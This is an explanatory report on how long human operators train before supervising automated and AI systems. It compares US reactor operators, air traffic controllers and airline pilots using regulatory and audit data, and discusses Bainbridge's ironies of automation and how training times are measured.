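# How long human operators need to train before they can supervise complex automated and AI systems

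## What does a person who supervises an automated system have to learn?

A supervisor is someone who monitors an automated system and can correct, override or stop it. Supervisors work in power stations, cockpits and a growing number of hospitals and offices, where computers do work that people used to do by hand. They have to notice when the system is going wrong and respond effectively, and learning to do so takes time, sometimes years. *Air Traffic Control Workforce* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, gives aviation officials' estimate that a new air traffic controller in the United States needs two to six years to get from application to full certification. Whether a figure like that is too long or too short depends on what the person has to learn and what the figure includes.

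### The job

Engineers call this work supervisory control. The name comes from ordinary management, in which a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, described the same pattern between a person and a computer. On their strict definition, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop on its own. It reads its sensors, works out a correction and acts on the process without waiting for an order. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

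They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening if necessary, and learning from the experience. Sheridan's *Automation*, a short undated statement, lists diagnosis as a separate function. His list is better for designing a course, because noticing that something is wrong and working out what is wrong are different skills.

Trainees have most difficulty with the middle of the cycle. In a chemical reactor, for example, a computer might hold the temperature steady by opening and closing a cooling valve. The supervisor monitors the system by looking over the displays. She detects a fault when she notices that the valve is further open than usual for the temperature, and diagnoses it when she works out whether the cooler has fouled or a sensor is faulty. She intervenes by taking over the valve herself or cutting the feed. Then she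 has to judge when the automation can control the reactor again, and hand back control with settings that suit the plant's current state.

How much of this a person does varies by system. In the nuclear plants that Sheridan and Hennessy considered, electronics triggered the emergency systems in extreme conditions, while people took the follow-up actions and handled the less threatening failures from start to finish.

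Writers on AI describe the supervisor's job in much the same way. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output and intervene to reduce risks. They add that to intervene, people must understand enough to recognise when to act and have enough control to do so. They also distinguish handover, where a person takes over from a system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence, from error detection, where the person has to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. Error detection is harder for the supervisor because the system may give no sign that anything is wrong.

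### The domain, the system and its failures

A supervisor needs to know the domain, the system and the ways the system fails. Domain knowledge covers what is being controlled, such as how a reactor core heats and cools, or how aircraft climb and how weather affects them. System knowledge covers the system's modes, limits and displays. Failure knowledge covers how the system goes wrong and how each failure looks to the supervisor. For example, a radiologist who checks software that flags bleeding in head scans needs to understand the brain and its haemorrhages, the tool and what its probability scores mean, and the kinds of scan on which the tool misses a bleed.

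American air traffic training teaches the domain and the system separately. Controllers direct aircraft themselves, so their job is broader than supervising a machine, but their training is unusually well documented. According to GAO, students at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) academy first spend 19 days on the fundamentals of flight, weather and procedures. They then take a course of 37 to 66 days for one type of facility, which includes simulator work. At their assigned facility, they learn its airspace, first in the classroom and on a simulator, then through on-the-job training, in which they practice on the live system while a qualified person supervises.

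Figures from air traffic control give a rough idea of how much of this carries over from one post to the next. A US Navy controller manual, in its *Table 12-4 TTH for Flight Planning Position*, allots 350 training hours to a controller's first approach-control position in a facility and 190 to each further one. These are administrative allowances, not measurements of learning, but if they match real needs, about 160 of the 350 hours cover things a controller doesn't have to relearn for the next position. Data on actual careers suggest that less carries over. The US National Academies' *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) estimates that controllers who started at a small airport facility and later moved to a busier one took an average of 1.4 years to certify at the first and another 1.6 years at the second. The busier facility also has harder traffic, so the 1.6 years include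 learning a harder job as well as a new system.

A trainee can learn the domain and the system during ordinary work, but learning how the system fails is harder, because a reliable system seldom fails and the automation may hide a failure when it happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that an automatic controller counteracts any drift in the process, so the trend may stay invisible until it is beyond control. In the chemical reactor above, the temperature reads normal while the valve opens further and further, until the valve is fully open.

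Training operators to handle failures of AI systems is still largely at the planning stage. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that a person working with an AI must learn about their own role and the AI, and how to interact with both the AI and the other people on the team. The report also calls for teams to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so that they can cope when the system fails, but it identifies this as a research gap and offers no tested method.

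### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in a paper on industrial process control why it is so hard to train operators for failures. She argued that a designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are essentially to watch the automation and take over when it fails, and nobody chose them because people are good at them.

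A supervisor needs practised skill to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. An operator who has spent years watching a computer do this work may control the process more like a beginner again. Knowledge also fades, because people easily retrieve only what they use often, and they do not retain classroom theory without practice. A supervisor who must step in at once also has no time to build a current picture of the plant, whereas operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

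Being out of practice matters most when the operator has to take over. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the usual actions may not work, and the operator needs more skill than during normal operation.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on the display. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Keeping a written log doesn't ensure attention either, since operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. And because companies install computers that decide faster and better than people, operators can't check the decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. One result is that people check an automated system less than its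 real failure rate warrants, which psychologists have since named automation complacency.

The last irony is Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful automated systems may need "the greatest investment in human operator training". Operators get practice on the job when alarms sound all day, but when they hardly ever have to step in, their employer has to provide that practice.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge did not think simulators would be enough to train operators. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, and learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic, and therefore expensive, one, but no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore wanted trainees to learn general problem-solving strategies. Written procedures can't cover every case either, so a company that trains its operators to follow instructions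 still relies on them to work out what to do when the instructions don't apply.

Bainbridge's argument has limits, some of which she noted herself. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the automation can shut the process down, and where a failure unfolds within seconds, no amount of training will make a person quick enough. The ironies apply to systems that somebody has to keep running, such as an aircraft in the air. The argument also rests on reasoning and a modest number of studies, most of them on the plants and cockpits of her day. It implies that practice must be more deliberate when failures are rarer, but it doesn't give a number of hours. Most supervisors in 1983 had been manual operators and still relied on those skills, and she reported a concern that their successors would not have them. *Ironies of Automation Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) reviewed her paper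 and later research.

### Hours, practice events and calendar time

There are at least three ways to measure how long training takes. One is to count hours of instruction. Another is to count practice events, such as landings, emergency drills or reactor start-ups. A third is to measure time to certification, which is the calendar time from the start of training to full qualification, including waiting and repeats.

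The Navy manual uses all of these. Under the heading *Total Training Hours*, it requires each facility to publish a maximum number of hours or approaches for every position, and a maximum number of calendar days. The entry for radar final controllers, who guide aircraft on the last stretch towards the runway, is in approaches, up to half of which may be simulated. Counting repetitions makes sense for a skill that consists of doing one thing well many times. It would also make sense for rare failures, where hours are nearly meaningless because a trainee can sit through a thousand hours of smooth running without meeting a fault.

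Trainees spend only part of each working week training, so dividing the required training hours by a full working week underestimates how long training takes. *Air Traffic NTI Relaunch* (2023), from the US controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), sets out a model 40-hour week in which a trainee spends 13.5 hours on a live position. Briefings before and after those sessions take 5.5 hours, team meetings take 2, and keeping current on positions already learned takes 4. The trainee spends the remaining 15 hours away from traffic. NATCA's *NTI Training the Workforce of the Future* (2025) sets an expectation of 15 to 18 hours for trainees who have no such positions to keep current. Under the same rules, trainees at many radar facilities must at a certain stage also spend four hours a week on a simulator. These hours do not count towards their on-the-job target,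 so the total number of training hours depends on whether simulator time is included.

Suppose Ana, a trainee, arrives at a radar facility with a target of 400 hours of on-the-job instruction. At 13.5 hours a week, she would need about 30 weeks. She completes the first 200 hours at that pace. Then the facility runs short of staff and assigns her to positions she is already qualified to work, which leaves 5 hours a week for instruction. All of these numbers are invented except the 13.5 hours.

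| What fills Ana's time | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Waiting for the facility's classroom and simulator course, then taking it | 20 |
| First 200 hours on live positions, at 13.5 hours a week | 15 |
| Last 200 hours on live positions, at 5 hours a week | 40 |
| Waiting for certification checks and for new instructors | 15 |
| Leave, sickness and public holidays | 14 |
| Total | 104 |

The trainee logged 400 hours over two years, an average of less than 4 hours a week. If the facility doubled her waiting time, she would take longer to certify without learning anything more. A rise in time to certification is therefore weak evidence that a job has become harder to learn.

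### Who is in the average

Published averages of time to certification usually cover only the people who certified. If six of ten trainees qualify after two years each and the other four drop out after three, the average for those who finished is two years. But the employer has paid for 24 years of trainees' time, or four years for each qualified supervisor. If the employer were more patient, and two of the four dropouts stayed and qualified after four years, the average would rise to two and a half years, although nobody had learned more slowly. A stricter time limit would lower the average without anyone learning faster.

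Shifts of this kind are large in the real data. The National Academies report that 81% of FAA hires from fiscal year 2010 reached certification, compared with 61% from 2019, so average training times for the two years cover different proportions of trainees. In recent years, most trainees have not finished. Of the 2024 hires, 2% had certified and 71% were still in training. Those who certify that soon are fast, and averaging only their times would make training look shorter than it is. The committee ended its table of average times at 2019 for this reason.

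Training time also depends on who is recruited. People who have already worked as controllers, usually in the military, certify faster and fail less often. GAO found that their share of new FAA trainees fell from 37% in 2019 to 20% in 2023. That drop should raise average training times even if the job and the teaching stay the same.

The certification times describe only people who passed the FAA's selection process and then stayed through training. Of the applicants without experience from 2017 to 2022 whom GAO could trace, about 4% began at the academy, and about 43% of those who began were no longer controllers or trainees by 2024. Some applicants dropped out for reasons other than ability, since 62% of the candidates invited to the FAA's aptitude test never took it. But everyone who began at the academy had passed that test, along with medical and security checks. A hospital or bank that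 picks supervisors for an AI system from its existing staff does not screen them this way, so it cannot assume that they would learn an equally difficult job in the same time.

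## How long do reactor operators, air traffic controllers and airline pilots train?

The best records of how long supervisors train come from jobs that require a government licence, because the regulator publishes the entry rules, training stages and tests. In the United States, a newcomer to the industry needs at least three years to become a reactor operator, while a new air traffic controller usually takes two to three years from hiring to become fully certified. An airline pilot takes years to learn to fly, but only about two months to learn a particular airliner and the airline's procedures for flying it. The three jobs differ most in how they divide the time between general preparation, which transfers to other systems, and training on one system, which mostly does not.

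### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses both the reactor operators who work a nuclear plant's controls and the senior reactor operators who direct them. According to the NRC's summary of the industry's entry rules, before formal training starts, a candidate for the reactor operator's licence needs a high school diploma and at least 18 months of experience at a nuclear plant or military reactor, or 27 months at another kind of power plant.

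The rules also specify what experience counts. One option is to work as a nonlicensed operator, who runs and checks equipment out in the plant. Candidates need six months in that role at the same site, 12 months at another plant with the same type of reactor, or 18 months at a plant with the other main type. US plants use either pressurised-water reactors, which keep the water in the core from boiling, or boiling-water reactors, which let it boil to make steam. Like the Navy's hour allowances for controllers, these durations look like administrative figures and not measurements of learning, but they show that the industry gives experience at another plant at most half the credit of experience at the same site.

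On-the-job training in the plant counts as experience, but classroom time and watching other people work do not. The candidate must also complete familiarisation tasks at the site before the course begins, and the time these take varies by candidate. A plant can let a candidate put off up to six months of the required experience until after the examination, but the NRC won't issue the licence until the candidate has made up the time.

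The site's own training programme usually lasts another 18 to 24 months. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*, it combines classroom, simulator and on-the-job training, and covers reactor theory, thermodynamics, the plant's components and systems, and emergency response. The industry calls the first part of this list generic fundamentals, knowledge that applies at any reactor, such as what makes a chain reaction speed up and how water carries heat out of the core. But most of the list is specific to one plant, covering how its systems work together and which procedure to follow when one of them fails.

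The licensing examination for reactor operators has a written paper and an operating test, and candidates typically take it over two weeks. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* describes a written paper of 75 multiple-choice questions, ranging from reactor theory to the plant's procedures. Candidates need 80%, or 60 correct answers, to pass it. The operating test follows, with a walkthrough of the plant and a demonstration on its simulator. Candidates for the senior licence answer 25 more questions and need 80% overall and 70% on the extra 25. They also take a harder operating test.

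Plant owners draft about nine in ten of these examinations, subject to the NRC's approval, but NRC examiners give all the operating tests and watch each candidate handle the simulator.

The licence covers only the plant where the operator trained, and it ends when the operator leaves the job. Previous work as a licensed operator can meet the experience requirement at the next plant, but the operator still has to train and pass the examination there. Tying the licence to one plant causes difficulties at new reactors, where the NRC examines operators before the startup tests are complete. The problems the NRC lists include how to hold a walkthrough before the plant exists, and how trainees can practise changing the reactor's output without a plant or a matching simulator.

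The minimum experience and the usual site programme together take 36 to 42 months for someone from a nuclear or military plant, and 45 to 51 months for someone from another kind of power plant. A new engineering graduate can train directly for the senior licence after 18 months of responsible work at a nuclear plant, so that route also takes 36 to 42 months. These totals are based on minimum requirements and typical course lengths, so trainees may take longer, for instance if they have to wait for a course to start.

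### Air traffic controllers

Controllers can start with no aviation experience. According to GAO, applicants in this group must be US citizens who are fluent in English and no older than 30 when they apply. They also need a bachelor's degree, a year of work experience, or a combination of the two. They then take an aptitude test that covers abilities such as memory, mathematics and spatial reasoning. From 2017 to 2022, 32% of test-takers scored too low to continue. Applicants with at least a year's experience as controllers can apply up to the age of 35, and they skip the aptitude test and the academy.

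Medical and security checks come next and can take longer than the academy. The average time for medical clearance varied between four and eight months from 2017 to 2022. Applicants who needed a further psychological evaluation have recently waited more than two years on average. These checks come before training starts, so GAO's range of two to six years from application to certification includes long periods without any training.

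At the FAA academy, students must score at least 70% in the test at the end of the 19-day basic course. They then take one of three courses:

- Most learn to work at an en route centre, where controllers use radar to direct aircraft that are cruising between airports. This course takes 59 days, and 59% of students were on it in fiscal year 2024.
- The course for airport towers takes 37 days and had 38% of the students.
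- The remaining 3% took a 66-day course for a single facility, the radar centre that handles arrivals and departures around New York.

All three include simulator work, and students again need 70% overall to graduate. The basic and second courses total 56 to 85 days. GAO gives four to six months for the whole academy, and weekends and gaps between classes may explain much of the difference.

Graduates then move to a facility, where they learn its airspace and do their on-the-job training one position at a time. In a tower, for example, one position covers taxiing aircraft and another covers take-offs and landings. Once certified on a position, a trainee can work it alone while learning the next one. The trainee becomes a fully certified controller after qualifying on every position. Controllers therefore don't take a single final examination as reactor operators do, and they do useful work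 long before they finish training.

*The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, from the FAA, says that new hires can progress in two to three years if their facility has enough controllers on duty to leave time for training. The FAA's press release for the plan (2026) gives a figure of more than two years, depending on how complex the facility is. If the two to three years include the academy, trainees spend roughly 18 to 32 months at the facility. The release also claims that advanced simulators can cut training times for new controllers by up to 27%, but it doesn't describe how this was measured.

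In April 2026, about 4,000 people were in air traffic controller training at the FAA. About 1,000 of them had already fully certified at another facility and were learning to control traffic at a new one.

Controllers can also get their general preparation at college instead of the academy. By the end of fiscal year 2025, the FAA had approved 11 college programmes whose graduates go straight to facility training once the agency hires them. They still have to pass the aptitude test and the medical and security checks. This route frees a place at the academy, but the students have spent two or four years on a degree, so an average measured from the hiring date would understate their training time.

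### Where controllers drop out

About 43% of academy entrants without experience had dropped out by 2024, according to GAO data. Of the 3,964 who started, 2,610 completed the academy, and 2,258 of those had certified or were still training at a facility. Nearly four in five of the losses (1,354 of 1,706) therefore occurred at the academy, although it takes up only a few months of a process that lasts years.

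That share will probably fall over time, because the count already includes everyone who failed at the academy, but some trainees still at a facility will fail or leave later. Later losses also cost the FAA more, since by then it has paid for the academy and often for a year or more of a qualified controller's time as an instructor.

The loss rate varies with people's backgrounds when they enter the academy. GAO broke its figures down by aptitude score and by whether applicants had attended a college with an air traffic control programme. The last column below is calculated from GAO's counts.

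| Group | Started at the academy | Completed it | Certified or still in training | Lost after starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,964 | 2,610 | 2,258 | 43% |
| Aptitude score of 100 | 522 | 371 | 332 | 36% |
| Aptitude score of 85 to 89.9 | 1,305 | 834 | 734 | 44% |
| Aptitude score of 80 to 84.9 | 307 | 176 | 137 | 55% |
| Attended a controller programme at college | 914 | 695 | 593 | 35% |
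| Did not attend one | 3,050 | 1,915 | 1,665 | 45% |

Even among people with a perfect aptitude score, more than a third didn't last. The college group did about as well as the top scorers, but it's hard to know whether that's because they learned something useful at college or because they were more committed to the career from the start. GAO describes the figures as illustrative because it had to combine three FAA databases that have no common identifier, and it excluded 233 records it couldn't rely on.

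FAA officials told GAO that some trainees quit because they decide the work doesn't suit them, and that others struggle because they have been sent to a facility far from family and friends. In June 2024 the FAA began offering graduates more facilities to choose from, but officials said it was too soon to know whether more of them stay.

### Airline pilots

Pilots do most of their training before an airline hires them. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026) describes a series of certificates that pilots earn by passing knowledge tests, oral evaluations and practical examinations. A private pilot can carry passengers but not for pay, a commercial pilot can do many kinds of paid flying, and an airline transport pilot can fly as an airline captain or first officer (the second pilot).

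The airline transport certificate normally requires 1,500 hours of flight time, though graduates of approved aviation degrees can start as first officers with 1,000 or 1,250. How long that takes depends on how often the pilot flies. If a pilot left flight school with 250 hours and then averaged 60 hours a month as a flying instructor (both figures are invented), reaching 1,500 would take about another 21 months. Pilots learn about weather, navigation and aircraft handling during those hours, but they may fly them in small propeller planes with little of an airliner's automation.

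Cadet programmes offer a more direct route in some countries. Airbus' sales brochure *Flight Training* (2023) describes one based on European rules. Cadets learn to fly, then to fly on instruments and in aircraft with more than one engine, and then to handle a jet and work as part of a crew. They finish with a type rating, which qualifies them to fly one type of aircraft. Going by the durations in the brochure, the programme takes roughly two years.

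Once an airline hires a pilot, it trains them on its own procedures and aircraft. For jets, the US regulation *§ 121.419 Pilots and flight engineers* (eCFR) requires at least 120 hours of ground school, or 110 for pilots who have already taken the preparatory course for the airline transport certificate. Both groups need another two hours on how to avoid and recover from stalls and other losses of control. The subjects include the aircraft's systems, limits and emergency procedures, and how the airline releases a flight.

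eCFR's *§ 121.424 Pilots* requires a first officer on a jet to fly the aircraft for at least 10 hours in training, and a captain for 20. An airline can replace those hours with an approved simulator course, for which the rule sets no minimum hours. The pilot practises a list of manoeuvres and then passes a proficiency check. The regulation text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal rules, allows the most realistic simulators to replace the aircraft for nearly everything. The main exceptions are the visual inspection of the aircraft, the supervised flying that follows the course, and the line check, a test on a normal airline flight. A pilot's first landing in the real aircraft may therefore be on a passenger flight, with an instructor in the other seat.

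Commercial schools give an idea of what a type rating involves in practice. For the Airbus A320, a common short-haul jet:

- BAA Training's *Airbus A320 Type Rating Course* lasts 35 days and 171 hours. Students do about three weeks of theory, three weeks in a simulator and a day in the aircraft.
- IFA Training's *A320 Type Rating Pilot Course* takes about 26 days. Its 68 hours of ground school and 52 hours of simulator time add up to 120 hours, and students then make four or six take-offs and landings in a real A320.
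- Simaero's *Airbus A320 Type Rating Training Course* has 16 days of practical training, in four-hour simulator sessions. Two of the 16 sessions are for the final skill test, one by day and one by night.

These advertisements give the planned training time for a trainee who keeps up, rather than the time people actually take. Even so, the longest course lasts only five weeks.

The best account of the whole sequence at a US airline comes from a weak source, an anonymous pilot posting on an internet forum as FlewNavy (2023). New hires at that airline spent two weeks on a general company introduction, two days on a fleet introduction and five weeks on an aircraft qualification course. They then typically flew two trips under supervision. This totals about two months, which fits the schools' figures reasonably well.

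Airlines call the supervised stage operating experience. The FAA's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) introduced a requirement that new pilots first watch at least two flights from the observer's seat in the cockpit. They then work on regular airline flights with a check pilot, an experienced pilot who supervises and assesses them. According to a legal interpretation by the FAA (2013), pilots in initial training on a jet need 25 hours of operating experience. The rule that created the present system (GovInfo) also requires at least four complete flights, of which the new pilot must fly at least two. This prevents pilots from meeting the minimum with a few long flights and very few landings.

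Pilots must then reach 100 hours of airline flying on the type within 120 days of passing their test, as a later FAA interpretation (2018) confirms. The 25 supervised hours count towards the 100. The aim is to consolidate what pilots have learned before they forget it. New first officers work under some restrictions until they reach 100 hours, unless their captain is a check pilot.

A newly qualified first officer doesn't supervise the aircraft alone, because the captain sits beside them and is in command. Airlines train first officers again when they promote them to captain, with more emphasis on leadership and decision-making. A reactor operator also works under a senior operator. Of the three, a certified controller comes closest to working a position alone.

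In 2010, Congress asked the FAA for the "optimal time" that airline pilots need to master their aircraft. The agency gave the question to a committee of specialists from 13 organisations. FAA's *Flightcrew Member Training Hours Requirement Review Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2010) contains the committee's charter and its May 2011 report. The committee declined to give a number and called a single list of tasks and times impractical, because the right length of training depends on the pilot's experience, the complexity of the aircraft, the kind of flying and the training equipment available.

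The committee recommended training to proficiency, in which an airline would work out what its pilots must be able to do and plan a course that a pilot of average skill could finish in the scheduled time. Pilots who fell short on a task would get extra sessions before moving on, and anyone who failed the final evaluation twice would fail the course. The committee still wanted to keep minimum hours in the rules, because the smallest operators have too few pilots and too little data to design courses this way. Minimum hours can keep an operator from skimping on training, but they don't show that a pilot who has completed them is competent.

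### General preparation and training on one system

The table below gives training times for the three jobs in months. For controllers, the count starts on the day of hiring, so it excludes the aptitude test and the wait for medical clearance. For pilots, the final column starts when an airline hires them.

| Job | General preparation | Training on one system |
|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator | 18 months' experience at a nuclear or military plant, or 27 at another power plant | 18 to 24 months at the site |
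| US air traffic controller without experience | 4 to 6 months at the academy | About 18 to 32 months at the facility |
| Airline first officer | About 24 months in a cadet programme, and often longer under the US hours rule | About 2 months, or up to 6 including the first 100 hours on the type |

Air traffic controllers spend at least three-quarters of their training time learning one facility, even if the academy takes the full six months. Pilots are at the other extreme, since their general preparation takes at least four times as long as learning a specific aircraft and airline.

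Reactor operators are harder to classify, because the split between general preparation and plant-specific training depends on where they got their experience. Someone from a coal-fired plant has spent more time on general preparation than on the reactor, while someone from a Navy submarine has split the time about evenly. Someone who worked at the same site from the start has spent all three or more years on the plant they will operate, apart from time on reactor theory and other fundamentals. Since the formal programme also takes place at the site and the licence is valid only there, it's fair to say that most of a reactor operator's training is usually specific to one plant too.

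The difference is probably because aircraft are more standardized than air traffic control facilities or nuclear plants. Airlines fly many copies of the same aircraft with the same cockpit, so a pilot can learn it in a simulator in Paris and fly it from Miami. No two control facilities have the same airspace, and even plants with the same type of reactor differ enough that the NRC licenses operators for one plant at a time. Pilots can also leave some of their learning until they are flying beside a captain who already knows the aircraft.

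## Does training get longer as systems become more sophisticated?

Training gets longer when the supervisor's job gets harder, and new technology can make a job harder or easier. American air traffic controllers take more than twice as long to certify at the most complex facilities as at the simplest. New equipment has sometimes shortened training. Training has also grown for reasons that have little to do with equipment, such as an accident that exposed bad courses.

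### Simple and complex air traffic facilities

The best like-for-like evidence comes from the FAA, which trains controllers for all its facilities and grades each facility's complexity from level 4 to level 12. The National Academies calculated how long new hires took, on average, to certify fully at their first facility. The table gives these averages in years, apparently by fiscal year of hire.

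| Facility level | 2010 | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 11 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| All levels | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

Among the 2019 hires, certification took an average of 1.6 years at level 4 and 4.3 years at level 11. Training time also rose with facility level for the 2015 hires, but less steeply. It barely rose for the 2010 hires, whose longest average was at level 4, the simplest facilities. That average is probably based on very few people, since the level 4 average later fell from 2.5 years for 2016 hires to 1.5 for 2017 hires. But even without level 4, the 2010 averages only range from 2.3 to 3.1 years.

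The FAA expects training to take longer at more complex facilities. Its targets for airport facilities are 1.5 years at levels 4 to 6, 2 years at levels 7 to 9 and 2.5 years at levels 10 to 12. The target for en route centres, which are all level 10 or above, is 3 years.

Differences between trainees don't seem to explain why centres take longer. According to the National Academies, the FAA assigns newcomers at random to train for either a centre or an airport facility, so the two groups should start with similar ability. Their failure rates at the academy were also close, at 31% and 32% for the 2019 hires.

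Airport facilities are harder to compare, because the FAA usually sends academy graduates to the simpler ones. From 2010 to 2024, only 7% of the graduates who first certified at an airport facility did so at levels 10 to 12. About half of all first certifications at those levels went to people who had already worked as controllers. Experienced people certify faster, so the averages probably understate how long a beginner would need at a complex airport.

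However, the levels grade how hard a facility's traffic is to handle and indicate little about how advanced its equipment is. The table is therefore good evidence that harder jobs take longer to learn, but it only weakly shows whether more sophisticated equipment does too. For that, it's more useful to look at how training times change when the equipment changes.

### The rise at en route centres

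The average training time at en route centres rose from 3.1 years for people hired in 2010 to 4.3 years for those hired in 2019. Over the same period, the average at facilities in levels 4 to 9 fell from about 2.7 years to 2.1.

New technology is a plausible cause, because the centres replaced their main computer system with one called ERAM during this period. *FAA Is Making Progress but Improvements in Its Air Traffic Controller Facility* (2013), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, describes managers in Memphis preparing to train their whole workforce on ERAM.

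But the timing doesn't fit that explanation well. For people hired between 2010 and 2015, the average at level 12 stayed between 2.6 and 3.1 years, and the averages at levels 10 and 11 were no higher. The level 12 average then rose to 3.4 years for 2016 hires and 4.2 for 2018 hires. If ERAM had made the job harder to learn, people who trained during the changeover should have taken longer too.

The Memphis managers expected newcomers to certify later because they planned to take certified controllers off traffic to help teach ERAM. A new system can delay newcomers in this less direct way even if it is no harder to learn than the old one.

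The pandemic fits the timing better. GAO reports that on-the-job training stopped or slowed at many facilities, which delayed certification for most trainees. *FAA Faces Controller Staffing Challenges*, a 2023 audit by the transport department's watchdog, had already found that training pauses over nearly two years significantly increased certification times. Someone hired for a centre in 2018 would normally still have been training when the pauses began.

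The pandemic can't explain the whole rise, though. The rise had already begun among the 2016 hires, many of whom would have finished before 2020. People hired for smaller facilities in 2019 also trained during the pandemic, yet they took about as long as earlier hires.

Falling success rates complicate the comparison. At centres, 80% of the 2010 hires certified, but 46% of the 2019 hires had done so by 2024, with another 13% still in training. The 4.3-year average excludes those still in training. If they all certified after six years, the average would rise to about 4.7 years.

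The share of people training for centres who failed at the academy also rose, from 7% to 31%. The academy could have become stricter, in which case those who passed should be faster learners, or the recruits could have been weaker, in which case those who passed would be slower.

Another possible cause is short staffing, which can keep trainees on positions they already know. But the National Academies found no apparent correlation between a facility's staffing level and the time its trainees spent in on-the-job training. The committee thought staffing might still matter at some of the largest facilities. Centres handled 24% more flights per controller in 2024 than in 2010, mainly because they had 15% fewer controllers.

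The committee did not identify the reason training times at centres were rising while success rates were falling, and it recommended that the FAA find out.

The rise may also have been temporary. 123ATC's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing Dashboard* (2026), an unofficial website, gives a recent average of 2.7 years for centres. It may count training time differently, so the figure isn't strictly comparable with 4.3 years. But if training times have returned to their earlier level, disruption probably caused the rise, rather than a permanently harder job.

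### How hiring can distort the average

The DOT Office of Inspector General reported that the average time to train a controller rose 41%, from 1.9 years in 2009 to 2.68 years in 2012, though such figures depend heavily on how training time is counted. Managers blamed new technology, redesigned airspace, poorly prepared recruits, more refresher training for certified controllers, and cuts in contractor support.

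The FAA grouped these figures by the year in which people certified. That distorts the average after a burst of hiring, because the fastest trainees finish first. Suppose half of all trainees need one year and the other half need three. A facility normally hires ten people a year, but one year it hires 40:

- One year later, 20 fast trainees from the large class certify alongside five slow ones from an earlier class. The average is 1.4 years.
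- Two years after that, the 20 slow trainees from the large class certify alongside five fast ones from a later class. The average is 2.6 years.

The published average has nearly doubled, although trainees needed two years on average throughout. The FAA hired heavily in 2008, so part of the 41% increase probably doesn't reflect longer training either.

### Military pilots before combat

Figures for military flying cover a longer period but are rougher. In 1916, British pilots could reach the Western Front with about 15 hours of solo flying. By 1944, American fighter pilots typically had more than 300 hours before combat. Their aircraft were several times faster and had radios, retractable landing gear and more complicated engines, so training seems to have lengthened as aircraft became more sophisticated.

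German pilots' training got shorter during the Second World War, even as their aircraft became more advanced and some pilots started to fly jets. According to the historian Williamson Murray, they had at least as many training hours as their British opponents early in the war, but only about half as many by the second half of 1943 and about a third a year later. Germany cut training because it was short of fuel and losing pilots faster than it could replace them. Heavy losses also help explain why Britain sent pilots to the front with so little training in 1916. Wartime training hours therefore reflect an air force's losses and resources at least as much as the complexity of its aircraft.

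A US Air Force fighter pilot now trains for roughly two years before joining an operational squadron. That includes a few hundred hours in the air, about the same order of magnitude as in 1944, even though the aircraft are far more complex. This is partly because pilots now do much of their practice in simulators, which flight hours don't include. Computers also help keep the aircraft stable, so pilots can spend more of their flying time learning to use sensors and weapons, a change that the number of flight hours doesn't reflect.

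### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room led the operators to think the valve had closed. They also judged from other instruments that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

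President Carter appointed a commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found serious deficiencies in the operators' training, which had not covered severe accidents enough.

Later that year, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which went on to run an accreditation system for training programmes. The NRC later required simulators that match the operator's own plant. Its *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* also describes a post-accident requirement that control room design reflect the state of the art in human factors, the study of how people use equipment.

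*§ 50.120 Training and qualification of nuclear power plant personnel*, a rule the NRC first issued in 1993, covers nine other groups of plant staff, including nonlicensed operators and shift supervisors. It requires a systems approach to training, in which the plant analyses each job, decides what a trainee must be able to do, and tests whether the trainee can do it. The plant must also revise the training as its equipment and procedures change, but the rule doesn't set a number of hours.

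The reforms probably lengthened operators' training, because they added accident practice to the existing material. The reactors were no more sophisticated than before the accident, but the industry had learned that the job had always required more than the courses taught. When training times rise over the decades, one possible reason is that the earlier training was too short.

### Shorter courses for drone pilots

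The US Air Force at first used pilots from crewed aircraft to fly its drones. Around 2010, it created a separate career for drone pilots, with its own training. Trainees learn the basics in a small propeller plane and practise flying on instruments in a simulator. They then move to a unit that teaches them to operate a particular drone. The training takes about a year, roughly half as long as a fighter pilot's.

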